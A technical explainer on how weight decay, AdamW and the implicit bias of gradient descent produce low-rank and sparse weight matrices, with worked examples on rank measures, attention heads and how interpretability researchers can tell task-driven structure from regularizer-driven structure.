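# Weight decay and implicit regularization as sources of low-rank and sparse weight matrices

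## Weight matrices, rank, sparsity and weight decay

Artificial neural networks store what they have learned in weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In many trained networks, these matrices are simpler than their size would allow. Some have low rank, which means that they respond to only a few independent directions in their input. Others contain many zeros or belong to neurons that contribute nothing. Often the weights as a whole are close to the smallest that would fit the training data. Some of this simplicity may come from the task, but some comes from weight decay, a routine training step that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, and from tendencies of gradient descent that act even without weight decay. Anyone who studies the weights to find out what a network computes has to tell these causes apart, which requires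 some terms from linear algebra and optimization.

### Singular values and rank

The simplest kind of deep network, the multilayer perceptron, alternates two operations. It multiplies a vector of numbers by a weight matrix, and then it applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation*, write the whole network as

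f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(⋯ φ(W₁x))),

where x is the input, φ the nonlinear function and W₁ to W_L the weight matrices. Each entry of an intermediate vector is one neuron. A row of the matrix before it holds the weights coming into that neuron, and a column of the matrix after it holds the weights going out.

The singular value decomposition factors any matrix W into three simpler ones, W = UΣVᵀ. When W is applied to an input, Vᵀ first rotates the input so that a certain set of perpendicular directions lines up with the coordinate axes. Σ then multiplies each coordinate by a non-negative number, and U rotates the result into the output space (either rotation may include a reflection). The multipliers are the singular values, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and the rank of W is the number of them above zero. For example, the output of a 1000-by-1000 matrix of rank 3 depends on only three linear combinations of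 its 1000 inputs. The matrix has a million entries, but it can be written as a 1000-by-3 matrix times a 3-by-1000 matrix, which together have only 6000.

For real networks, the exact rank of a weight matrix is nearly useless, because it counts a singular value of 0.0000001 the same as one of 10. The error from dropping the small singular values is more informative. The best rank-r approximation of a matrix keeps the r largest singular values, and its squared error, summed over all entries, is the sum of the squares of the singular values it drops. Balzano and colleagues trace this classical theorem to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936. A matrix has approximately low rank when the error is small for a small r. There are several ways to measure this, and they can give very different results for the same matrix.

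### Four measures of approximate rank

The most literal way to measure the rank of a weight matrix is to count the singular values above a threshold. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, divide every singular value by the largest and count the ratios above 0.001. The count depends on the threshold and ignores differences among the values above it.

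Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values) divided by the square of the largest singular value. It needs no threshold. Because the singular values are squared, the largest ones dominate it. Stable rank is one of the measures that Martin and Mahoney (2018) track during training in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*.

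Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in *The Effective Rank*. To compute it, one divides each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and then takes exp(H), where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ is the entropy of the shares. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, so the effective rank is the number of equal singular values that would give the same entropy. It lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

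*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) uses a measure called pseudo-rank for attention layers. Pseudo-rank is the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of the sum of all the singular values.

Suppose a matrix has ten singular values, one equal to 10 and the other nine equal to 1. Each of the nine is a tenth of the largest, far above the 0.001 cutoff, so the threshold count is 10. The squares add up to 109, and dividing by the largest square, 100, gives a stable rank of 1.09. The singular values add up to 19, so their shares are 10/19 for the largest and 1/19 for each of the others. The entropy of these shares is about 1.73, which gives an effective rank of exp(1.73), or about 5.7. The nine largest values add up to 18, which is 94.7% of the total and just short of the 95% threshold, so the pseudo-rank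 is 10.

| Measure | Rule | Values 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Ten equal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | values above 0.001 of the largest | 10 | 10 |
| Stable rank | sum of squares ÷ largest square | 1.09 | 10 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the shares | about 5.7 | 10 |
| Pseudo-rank | fraction needed for 95% of the sum | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

This matrix is almost rank-one by stable rank but has no low-rank structure by pseudo-rank. The near miss at 94.7% does not explain the high pseudo-rank. If each singular value is repeated ten times, to make a hundred, the pseudo-rank is still 91 of 100, compared with 95 of 100 for a perfectly flat spectrum.

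Both readings have some merit. Keeping only the strongest direction gives a squared error of 9 out of 109, about 8%, so the rank-one copy does well on a typical random input. But it returns zero for any input along one of the other nine directions. A network that needed those directions for rare inputs would lose them entirely, and stable rank would not reflect this loss. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) prefer effective rank for this reason in *Spectral Weight Decay*, and they support the choice with a test on a LLaMA-type language model trained with a penalty designed to lower rank. Cutting each matrix down to its effective rank preserved the model's quality, while cutting further degraded it sharply. This is good evidence for models trained this way, but it does not make effective rank the natural cutoff for every spectrum. In the worked example, a cutoff at 6 would keep five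 of the nine weaker directions and discard four that are equally strong. A claim that a layer "has low rank" therefore means little without the measure and any threshold used.

### Sparse weights and sparse neurons

A matrix has sparse weights when most of its entries are zero or negligible. A layer has sparse neurons when whole neurons contribute nothing to the network's output, either because their incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the neuron's input) are all zero, or because their outgoing weights are. Deleting these neurons doesn't change the function the network computes. A ReLU neuron can also be dead despite having sizeable weights, if its input is negative for every example.

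Missing neurons limit the rank. If 400 of the 512 rows of a matrix are zero, its rank is at most 112. Scattered zeros impose no such limit. The identity matrix of size 512, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is 99.8% zeros and has full rank. Low rank doesn't require zeros either, since a matrix filled with ones has rank 1.

Unlike rank, sparsity depends on the coordinates used to write the matrix. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has three zeros among its four entries. After the input and output axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same linear map has rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), with no zeros. Both matrices have rank 1 and a single non-zero singular value, equal to 1. Roy and Vetterli prove that rotations leave the effective rank unchanged. Rotations also leave the other three measures unchanged, since all four use only the singular values.

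A pattern of zeros is therefore meaningful only if the network itself determines the coordinate axes. In a multilayer perceptron, ReLU does this by acting on each neuron separately, so rotating the vector of neurons just before the ReLU would generally change what the network computes. Zeros in those coordinates are therefore meaningful. When there is no nonlinear function between two matrices, the coordinates between them can be chosen freely.

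### L2 regularization and AdamW

Networks learn by gradient descent. On a small random batch of examples, the training program computes how the loss, a number that measures the network's errors, changes with each weight, and then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. With random batches the method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. L2 regularization adds to the loss a penalty of λ times the sum of all squared weights. The gradient of this penalty is 2λW, so a step with learning rate μ becomes, as Galanti and colleagues write it out,

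W_new = W − μ(∇L + 2λW) = (1 − 2μλ)W − μ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the batch. The second form makes the effect plain: every weight first shrinks by the fraction 2μλ and then takes its ordinary step. For plain SGD, then, L2 regularization and weight decay are the same thing up to a constant that involves the learning rate.

For Adam they are not. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the pull of the penalty too. Suppose two weights have the same value but the first typically receives gradients a hundred times larger. Then the penalty pulls on the first about a hundred times more weakly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay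 Regularization*, prove that no choice of penalty strength makes up for this, and they propose AdamW, which takes the decay out of the gradient and applies it separately. In the form now usual, which Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, sets out, the update is

θ_new = θ − γ(λθ + u) = (1 − γλ)θ − γu.

Here θ stands for the weights, γ for the learning rate and u for Adam's rescaled gradient. Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction γλ, whatever its gradient. Andriianov and colleagues describe AdamW as the standard optimizer in modern training. A decay strength of λ = 0.1 is common, and Kobayashi and colleagues list GPT-3, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and the Vision Transformer among the models that used it.

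Chou's baseline for image recognition has a maximum learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, so weight decay removes at most 0.01% of each weight per step. At that maximum rate, a weight with no gradient opposing the decay would halve in about 6,900 steps. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 shrinks the weights half as fast, although its λ is two hundred times smaller, so comparing λ alone between papers can mislead. Loshchilov and Hutter's original AdamW makes comparison harder still because it does not multiply λ by the base learning rate.

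Decay also helps set the overall size of the weights. Chou assumes that late in training the updates no longer depend on the current weights and have a steady average squared size C. Each step then multiplies the squared norm of the weights by (1 − γλ)² and adds γ²C. The two effects balance when the squared norm is about γC/(2λ), so doubling λ halves the squared norm at balance. Under this assumption, the optimizer's settings determine the ratio of weight size to update size.

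The shrinking step cannot change a matrix's rank by itself. Andriianov and colleagues point out that ordinary decay multiplies all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, which leaves each of the four measures unchanged. Where weight decay does lower rank, it must do so in combination with the gradient.

### Implicit bias

Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example, which it fits whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. Infinitely many pairs, such as (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3), fit the example with zero squared error. Gradient descent on this loss always changes both weights by the same amount, because the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), it therefore converges to (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm.

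Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to end at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, with no term in the loss to favour them. It depends on details that may seem unimportant, such as the starting point. If training starts from (1, −1), the same rule stops at (2, 0), a solution with a zero in it and a larger norm. Martin and Mahoney make a corresponding distinction between explicit regularization, which adds a term to the loss, and implicit regularization, which works through an operation such as stopping training early. AdamW's decay doesn't fit neatly into either category because it is not a term in the loss, but the engineer chooses it on purpose and can turn it off. It therefore counts here as a regularizer, meaning anything that pulls training toward some weights regardless of the data. Implicit bias is what remains when λ = 0. Balzano and colleagues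 note that much of the literature studies networks without any explicit regularization, and that training dynamics can still produce low-rank weights.

### What an untrained matrix looks like

Showing that training has lowered a weight matrix's rank requires knowing its initial rank. Networks start from random weights, and a random matrix has full rank. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) proves this for entries drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The singular values of a full-rank matrix can still vary widely. For a large square matrix of independent random entries, they follow what Martin and Mahoney call the quarter-circle law. In suitable units, their density is √(4 − s²)/π for s between 0 and 2, so they spread from the maximum down to zero.

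Each measure of approximate rank therefore has its own starting value. Under the quarter-circle law, the squared singular values have an average of 1 and a maximum of 4, so a random n-by-n matrix has a stable rank of n/4. Integrating over the same curve gives an effective rank of about 0.8n and a pseudo-rank of about 0.77. These values also depend on the matrix's shape. If a matrix has four times as many rows as columns, its singular values range from 0.5 to 1.5, so none are near zero, and its stable rank is 0.44 times the number of columns.

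A 512 by 512 layer therefore has a stable rank near 128 before training. Martin and Mahoney trained a small network with two such layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the stable rank fell by about half. All the singular values stayed above zero. In the second layer, the Frobenius norm hardly changed, but the largest of the 512 singular values grew by a factor of about 1.4. This roughly doubled its square, which alone accounts for the fall in stable rank.

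Weight decay shrinks what remains of the initial weight matrix. At a constant decay of one part in ten thousand per step, less than a ten-thousandth of the initial weights' original size remains after 100,000 steps. After such a run, the random spectrum still shows what an unstructured matrix looks like, but it no longer describes a remnant of the initial weights.

### The cap on attention products

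Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need another baseline. They represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and move information between tokens through attention heads. In the notation of Kobayashi and colleagues, a head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, each of which compresses a token vector of length d_m into a shorter one of length d_k, the head size. The head scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of their compressed vectors, so the score depends on the two matrices only through their product W_QK = W_KᵀW_Q. A value matrix W_V also compresses each token vector, and a projection matrix P expands the result back to length d_m, so the head's output depends on these two matrices only through their product W_VP = PW_V.

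Both products are d_m-by-d_m matrices, but their rank cannot exceed d_k, the inner dimension of each product. With token vectors of length 768 and a head size of 64, W_QK has at most 64 non-zero singular values out of 768. Random matrices reach this cap exactly, because the rank of a product of random matrices is the smallest dimension involved, as *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* also shows. Such a head therefore uses a twelfth of the available directions before training starts, regardless of the data or weight decay, and only a rank well below 64 calls for an explanation. The cap can also distort a pseudo-rank that is reported as a fraction. The same head has a pseudo-rank of at most 61 out of 64 if the denominator includes only the singular values that can be non-zero, but at most 61 out of 768 if it includes all of them.

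The inner coordinates of a head are another example of the free choice mentioned above. Multiplying W_Q and W_K by the same rotation leaves W_QK unchanged (setting aside designs that encode a token's position by rotating queries and keys). Such a rotation may therefore remove a pattern of scattered zeros from a query matrix without changing the head's behaviour or the singular values of W_QK.

### Why the origin of the structure matters

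Interpretability researchers try to work out from a network's internals which algorithm it has learned. Comparisons with random matrices gave them a reason to look at the few strongest directions. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) found that most singular values of trained matrices have the same statistics as those of random matrices, and that only the directions with the largest singular values differ. This suggests that those directions may encode what the network learned. From there, it is easy to interpret the structure as a trace of the algorithm, and low rank as a sign that the algorithm is simple.

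Engineers choose the weight decay coefficient λ, often by copying the value from an earlier model. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger decay lowers the rank of attention matrices, though the usual value of 0.1 left them near full rank. A matrix's rank therefore depends partly on the choice of λ. If a researcher finds three dominant directions in an attention head, the task may have needed exactly three, or a smaller λ might have left a fourth.

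## What it means for weight structure to reflect the computation

To tell whether the task or the regularizer limited an attention head to three directions, a researcher has to ask which other weights would have fit the data equally well, and whether they compute the same function (give the same output for every input). There are four possible cases, each with an example small enough to work out by hand.

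### Structure that every solution shares

Suppose a single linear layer, y = Wx, has two inputs and two outputs. Its training set has two examples, which map the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same output, (1, 2). The first example determines the first column of W and the second determines the second column, so the only matrix that fits has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Its rank is 1. Every training procedure that reaches zero error ends at this matrix, wherever it starts.

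The same holds for any linear map M if the training inputs span the whole input space. An L2 penalty does not alter the rank. The best penalized fit is

W = MΣ(Σ + λI)⁻¹,

where Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Both Σ and Σ + λI are invertible, so W has the same rank as M at every λ. When Σ = I, the formula reduces to M/(1 + λ), the single-matrix result of Kobayashi and colleagues. In this situation, the rank of the weights is a fact about the task. Noise in the training targets would add small singular values, so with real data the match is only approximate.

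### Structure that separates equivalent weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, f(x) = abx, and the data require f(x) = x. Every pair with ab = 1 computes this function. For example, (1, 1), (−2, −0.5) and (10, 0.1) all do, with sums of squares 2, 4.25 and 100.01. Since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab, the sum is smallest when a = b, so weak weight decay leads to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Finding |a| = |b| in a trained network is therefore evidence about how it was trained, but doesn't help identify the function it computes.

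Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, call this freedom a rescaling symmetry, meaning that multiplying one group of weights by any non-zero number c and dividing another group by c leaves the loss unchanged. They note that the noise in SGD also pushes such factors toward equal size, so the balance may not come from weight decay. Longer products have more freedom. For a linear network with n extra internal layers, *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data* (2023) shows that gradient descent does not act in n + 1 directions, and that weight decay makes the weights settle in all of them.

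The same freedom can change the rank of a matrix. Let A be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and let B have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). In the product AB, the second column of A multiplies only the zeros in B's second row, so setting that column to zero lowers the rank of A from 2 to 1 without changing AB. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the value and output matrices of an attention head as an example of this freedom. The rank of their product W_VP is a property of what the head does, but the rank of W_V alone may not be.

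Networks that compute the same function can also have zeros in different places. Suppose each input passes through its own chain of two weights, w₂w₁x. To ignore an irrelevant input, the network needs w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, and only the first choice puts a zero in the first layer. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) analyse networks of this form and prove that gradient descent on the full dataset rarely removes all the irrelevant inputs in the first layer. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the probability is at most 1 in 1,024. Mini-batch SGD does remove them there, even without weight decay, if the labels are noisy or the model cannot fit them exactly. They therefore call sparsity in the first layer an artifact of the training procedure. The zeros still show where the network discards an input, but a researcher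 could not infer that location from the task.

### Structure that decides between functions

Suppose a model stores a 2-by-2 table of numbers, and the training data contain three of its four entries, all equal to 1. Any value for the fourth entry fits the data, but the table has rank 1 if that value is 1 and rank 2 otherwise.

The choice depends on how the model stores the table. If the table is a single weight matrix, a weak L2 penalty shrinks the fourth entry to 0 because the data doesn't constrain it, and the table has rank 2. If the model stores the table as a product of two 2-by-2 matrices, the same penalty leads to a fourth entry of 1 and a table of rank 1. This happens because the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given table is then twice the sum of the table's singular values. That minimum is 4.47 when the fourth entry is 0, and it reaches its lowest value, 4, when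 the fourth entry is 1.

Here the rank is part of the computation because it depends on the model's answer for the missing entry. But the three known entries did not determine the rank. If the true table has rank 1, the factored model generalizes correctly because its bias toward low rank happens to suit the task. The small-norm solutions that networks can reach on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, are a larger example of this.

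### Structure in directions the data never use

For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a linear layer's weights W is gxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient with respect to its output. Every row of gxᵀ is a multiple of xᵀ, so plain gradient descent can change the rows of W only by adding combinations of the training inputs. If a direction v is perpendicular to all of these inputs, then gxᵀv = 0, and Wv keeps its random initial value throughout training unless there is weight decay, which multiplies Wv by 1 − γλ at each step, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient.

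Suppose a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs is trained on 100-pixel images, and 80 of the pixels are zero in every image. The 80 columns of W for those pixels receive no gradient, so without weight decay they keep their random initial values and W has rank 100. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay λ = 0.1, 100,000 steps shrink these columns to about e⁻¹⁰, or 1/22,000, of their initial size. Only the other 20 columns keep any appreciable size, so the measured rank, counting singular values above 0.001 of the largest, falls from 100 to at most 20. The shrunken weights only ever multiplied zeros, so shrinking them doesn't change the layer's output on any of the images.

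*A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) shows that, in a linear network with one output, the part of the weight vector outside the span of the training inputs decays as e^(−λt), where λ is the weight decay strength and t is the training time. Without weight decay, this part stays constant. When many weight vectors fit the training examples equally well, an arbitrarily small weight decay leads to the one with the smallest norm.

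The argument can fail with Adam, which rescales each gradient entry separately and so can push a row of W out of the span of the inputs. This doesn't affect the weights on an input that is always zero, because their gradients are exactly zero and only AdamW's decay changes them. The corner pixels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are always zero. Beneventano and colleagues show that the weights on such pixels go to zero if and only if training includes weight decay.

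A language model's input embedding matrix holds one vector per token, and a token that never occurs in training gets no gradient for its vector (unless the model uses the same matrix to predict tokens). *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses this to find tokens that a model has hardly seen. Their vectors shrink toward zero under weight decay and otherwise stay at their initial size, which is usually small, so an unusually short vector suggests that the model has hardly seen the token. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo v1.7, prompts designed to make the model repeat a token confirmed 178 of 993 candidates. The small vectors show which tokens were missing from the training text, but not how the model processes the tokens it did see.

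Unused directions can also occur in hidden layers. Bushnaq and colleagues show that if the activations entering a layer satisfy a linear relation on every training example, this frees as many weights as the next layer has neurons, and weight decay tends to push those free weights to zero. The example of the dead pixels carries over only partly, because earlier layers keep changing during training, so a direction that is empty at the end may have carried a signal at the start. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) theoretically analyzes a simpler case, networks with no nonlinear functions between their layers. It finds that learning in these networks stays within a small subspace and that weight decay drives the singular values outside it to zero.

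### What counts as unused

Whether a direction is unused depends on which inputs matter. The table model's fourth entry is an unused direction only if no input looks it up; otherwise, its value affects which function the model computes. Krogh and Hertz tested their linear network on inputs that varied equally in all directions, so the leftover initial weights added directly to its error.

Low rank can affect a network's robustness to tampered inputs even when it has no effect on the training data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies classifiers whose training inputs all lie in a subspace. It proves that, under certain conditions on the subspace's dimension, a small change to an input perpendicular to the subspace can change the network's classification. This happens because the initial weights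 in those directions remain after training. L2 regularization or a smaller initialization makes the network more robust.

The boundary between used and unused directions is gradual. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variance, but many of the others still account for a little. Krogh and Hertz's equations imply that a linear network with an L2 penalty keeps a fraction A/(A + λ) of the weight that best fits the data in each direction, where A is proportional to the sum of the squared training inputs along that direction. With λ = 0.1, the fraction is 99% for A = 10, 50% for A = 0.1 and 1% for A = 0.001. Weight decay can therefore also suppress weights in directions where the inputs are small but not zero, which changes the outputs.

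### From simple weights to a simple computation

One tempting argument for reading an algorithm's simplicity off the weights has this form:

1. The weights are simple (for example, of low rank).
2. Training had no preference for simple weights.
3. Therefore the computation is simple.

The argument has some force if both premises are true. Low-rank solutions are usually a tiny fraction of all the solutions that fit the data, so a training procedure with no preference for low rank would be unlikely to find one unless the data required it. But the second premise, that training has no such preference, is rarely safe to assume. Weight decay creates one in many models, and turning it off may not remove the preference entirely. Beneventano and colleagues found an effect in mini-batch SGD that occurs even at λ = 0 and grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size.

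Simple weights can also implement a complicated computation. If the first layer has rank 1, the rest of the network receives only one linear combination of the inputs, whatever caused the low rank. The later layers can still compute an arbitrarily complicated function of that one number. Low rank therefore means that the layer depends on few directions of its input, but not that the whole computation is simple or that the task required so few directions.

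### From a changing rank to no information

The opposite argument dismisses the structure altogether:

1. On the same data, the rank of the weights changes with λ.
2. The computation stays the same.
3. Therefore the rank says nothing about the computation.

The second premise can be false, because an L2 penalty can lower rank by changing the function the network computes. Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed two multiplied matrices that learn a linear map under this penalty. For suitably scaled inputs, each singular value s of the target map becomes s − λ in the learned map, or zero if λ is at least s. In their example, the target has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At λ = 0.5, these become 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The rank falls from 5 to 3, and the network ignores two input directions that it would respond to without the penalty.

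The length of training can have the same effect. Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained small transformers on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97. These networks first memorize the training examples and only much later generalize to new ones, a delay known as grokking. The smallest model took about 157,000 steps to generalize at λ = 0.1 but about 25,000 at λ = 1.0. At 50,000 steps, the model trained at λ = 1.0 would have learned the general rule and the other would not have, so any difference in rank could reflect that difference in computation. Comparing them after both have generalized would be fairer.

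Two networks that are each 90% accurate may fail on different examples, so equal accuracy does not establish the second premise either. The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues is a stricter check. It is the average squared difference between two networks' outputs over a set of inputs, so it is zero only if the outputs match on every input in the set.

Weight decay can make a weight matrix a better guide to what the network does, even when the computation stays the same. In the example with the dead pixels, weight decay lowers the rank from 100 to at most 20, the number of pixels that ever vary. The rank at λ = 0 mostly reflects the random initial weights.

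### Changing the regularizer

The two arguments fail because each assumes something that an experiment could test. The most direct test is a regularizer ablation, which means training the same model on the same data with a different λ. Each of the four situations should produce a different combination of results, as long as the penalty is weak enough that the network still fits the training data.

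| Role of the structure | Structure when λ changes | Outputs on the training inputs | Outputs on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every solution shares it | stays | same | same |
| Separates equivalent weights | changes | same | same |
| Decides between functions | changes | same | different |
| Lies in unused directions | changes | same | different only if they leave the directions the data use |

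If the structure changes when the weight decay coefficient λ changes, the data alone did not determine it. If the structure stays the same, we can conclude less, because an implicit bias may be producing it at every λ. Also varying the batch size, learning rate and initial weights can expose some of these biases, but no finite set of runs can rule out all of them.

Changing λ everywhere also makes it hard to attribute the result to one part of the network. To isolate the effect on attention, Kobayashi and colleagues varied the decay only in the attention layers and kept it fixed elsewhere. Unused directions are easier to deal with, because a researcher can project the rows of W onto the span of the layer's inputs before measuring the rank. In the pixel example, the measured rank is then at most 20 with or without weight decay.

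### Changing the task

The complementary experiment keeps the regularizer and changes the data. If the rank of the weights follows the rank of the target map, the task at least partly influences it. If the rank stays the same, the cause may be the regularizer, the architecture or something common to both tasks. Changing the inputs and the labels separately helps, because new labels for the same images would not change the 80 dead pixels, so the bound of 20 would still hold however complicated the labels were.

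Weight structure can depend on the task without being required by it. Suppose the three known entries of the table are 1, 2 and 2, with the 1 in the top left corner. A fourth entry of 4 would give a rank-1 table whose only nonzero singular value is 5. A fourth entry of 1 gives a rank-2 table with singular values of 3 and 1, which add up to only 4, so the factored model with a weak penalty settles on this table. When the three known entries were all 1, the model settled on a rank-1 table. The rank changed with the data, although either rank could fit the data in both cases.

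Weight decay may affect the two tasks differently even if λ is the same. It works against the gradient of the loss, and a harder task may keep that gradient large for longer.

### Removing the structure

A third experiment alters the trained weights, for example by deleting singular directions, and measures the damage to the network's performance. This tests directly whether the network uses those directions, while the other two experiments give only indirect evidence. Deleting the weights on the dead pixels would do no damage on ordinary images. Deleting the single direction of the rank-one table would erase all four entries, including the one determined by the penalty. Damage is therefore evidence that the network uses a direction, but it doesn't show whether the direction came from the data or from the regularizer.

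A small approximation error in the weights can cause a large loss of accuracy. Xu subtracted the initial weights from the final ones, kept only the strongest directions of each difference, and rebuilt the network from them. In the smallest model, keeping 64 of the 128 directions preserved about 90% of the differences' sum of squares, but accuracy fell from about 99% to 67% at λ = 0.1 and to 3.5% at λ = 1.0. Xu concludes that the network's algorithm depends on many weak directions spread across all its matrices.

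Weight decay is another possible explanation. At λ = 1.0 and Xu's learning rate of 0.001, 25,000 steps of decay shrink the initial weights to e⁻²⁵ of their size, so the difference between final and initial weights contains almost the whole random initial matrix, with its sign reversed. Dropping the weaker directions of this difference puts part of the initial matrix back into the network. The spectrum is consistent with this, since Xu needed about half of the directions to reach 90% of the sum of squared singular values, close to the 51% that the quarter-circle law gives for a square random matrix. Stronger decay also tends to leave smaller final weights, so the same random remnant would do more harm, as it did at λ = 1.0. Truncating the final weights instead would show how much of the damage came from the network's own weak directions.

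## How weight decay lowers the rank of weight matrices

Weight decay alone cannot change the rank of a matrix, so it can lower the rank only together with the gradient of the loss. Researchers have derived two ways this can happen. The first arises when a network multiplies two weight matrices directly, as an attention head does. An L2 penalty on the two matrices then penalizes the nuclear norm of their product (the sum of its singular values), which sets weak singular values to zero. The second can arise in any layer trained with SGD. Each update has low rank and weight decay erases old updates, so the weights come to consist mostly of a limited number of recent updates.

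This difference matters when interpreting the weights. The penalty on a product removes directions that contribute too little to fitting the data, whereas old updates decay at the same rate regardless of how much they contributed.

### From squared weights to the nuclear norm

Suppose W = ABᵀ. The value-output product of an attention head, W_VP = PW_V, has this form with A = P and B = W_Vᵀ. Let W = USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, keeping only the non-zero singular values. Then UᵀWV = S, and the nuclear norm is

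‖W‖_* = Tr(S) = Tr(UᵀABᵀV),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The last expression equals the sum of the entries of UᵀA, each multiplied by the matching entry of VᵀB. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum is at most the product of the two Frobenius norms. Multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ cannot increase a Frobenius norm, so

‖W‖_* ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The second inequality holds because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² is never negative.

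The two sides are equal when the factors are balanced, which means that AᵀA = BᵀB. In that case

WWᵀ = ABᵀBAᵀ = AAᵀAAᵀ = (AAᵀ)².

The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, so here they are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. Their sum, the nuclear norm of W, is ‖A‖². Balance also makes ‖A‖² equal to ‖B‖², so the nuclear norm equals half the sum of the squared norms.

If the inner dimension is at least the rank of W, then W has balanced factors, such as A = U√S and B = V√S. The nuclear norm of W is therefore the smallest value that ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) can take for a given W.

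Kobayashi and colleagues apply this to a loss of the form

L(ABᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

Because of the ½, their λ is twice the coefficient in the usual definition of L2 regularization. By the inequality above, this loss is at least L(W) + λ‖W‖_*, and the two are equal when A and B are balanced.

The nuclear norm lowers rank because its penalty has the same slope however small a singular value gets. The penalty on a singular value s is λs, which has slope λ, so s stays at zero if raising it would lower the loss at a rate below λ. An L2 penalty of (λ/2)s² has slope λs, which approaches zero as s does, so even a slight benefit to the fit keeps s positive.

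### Balance at every stationary point

The inequality alone doesn't show that training ends with balanced factors. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that it does whenever training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero. Let G be the negative gradient of L with respect to the product W. By the chain rule, the gradient is zero for both factors when

GB = λA and GᵀA = λB.

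Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ gives AᵀGB = λAᵀA. Transposing the second and multiplying by B gives AᵀGB = λBᵀB. The left sides are the same, so AᵀA = BᵀB for any λ above zero. The proof holds for any differentiable loss that depends on A and B through their product. The other weights of the network can take any values, so the result applies to every head of a transformer at once.

Substituting the balanced factors into GB = λA gives GV = λU. This means that along each singular direction the product keeps, a small increase in the singular value would lower the unpenalized loss at a rate of λ. At a local minimum where the inner dimension is larger than the product's rank, no missing direction would lower the loss faster than that. The rank is therefore the number of directions that improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. It depends on both the data, through G, and the choice of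 λ.

Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that a pair A, B is a local minimum of the L2-regularized loss if and only if the factors are balanced and their product is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm loss among matrices of rank at most the inner dimension. They credit Wang and Jacot with an earlier version for products without a narrow inner dimension. The theorem doesn't determine which minimum training will reach. Gradient descent on the factors can take a different path from gradient descent on the product and end at a different solution.

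### How fast the factors become balanced

Large language models usually stop training well before they reach a stationary point, so a result about stationary points might not apply to them. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore study the path of training under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. With time in suitable units, the factors follow

dA/dt = GB − λA and dB/dt = GᵀA − λB.

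The rate of change of AᵀA is then AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA − 2λAᵀA, and the rate of change of BᵀB is AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA − 2λBᵀB. The terms with G are identical, so they cancel in the difference:

d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB).

The imbalance shrinks as e^(−2λt), regardless of the data or how complicated the rest of the network is. If λ = 0, it stays at its initial value.

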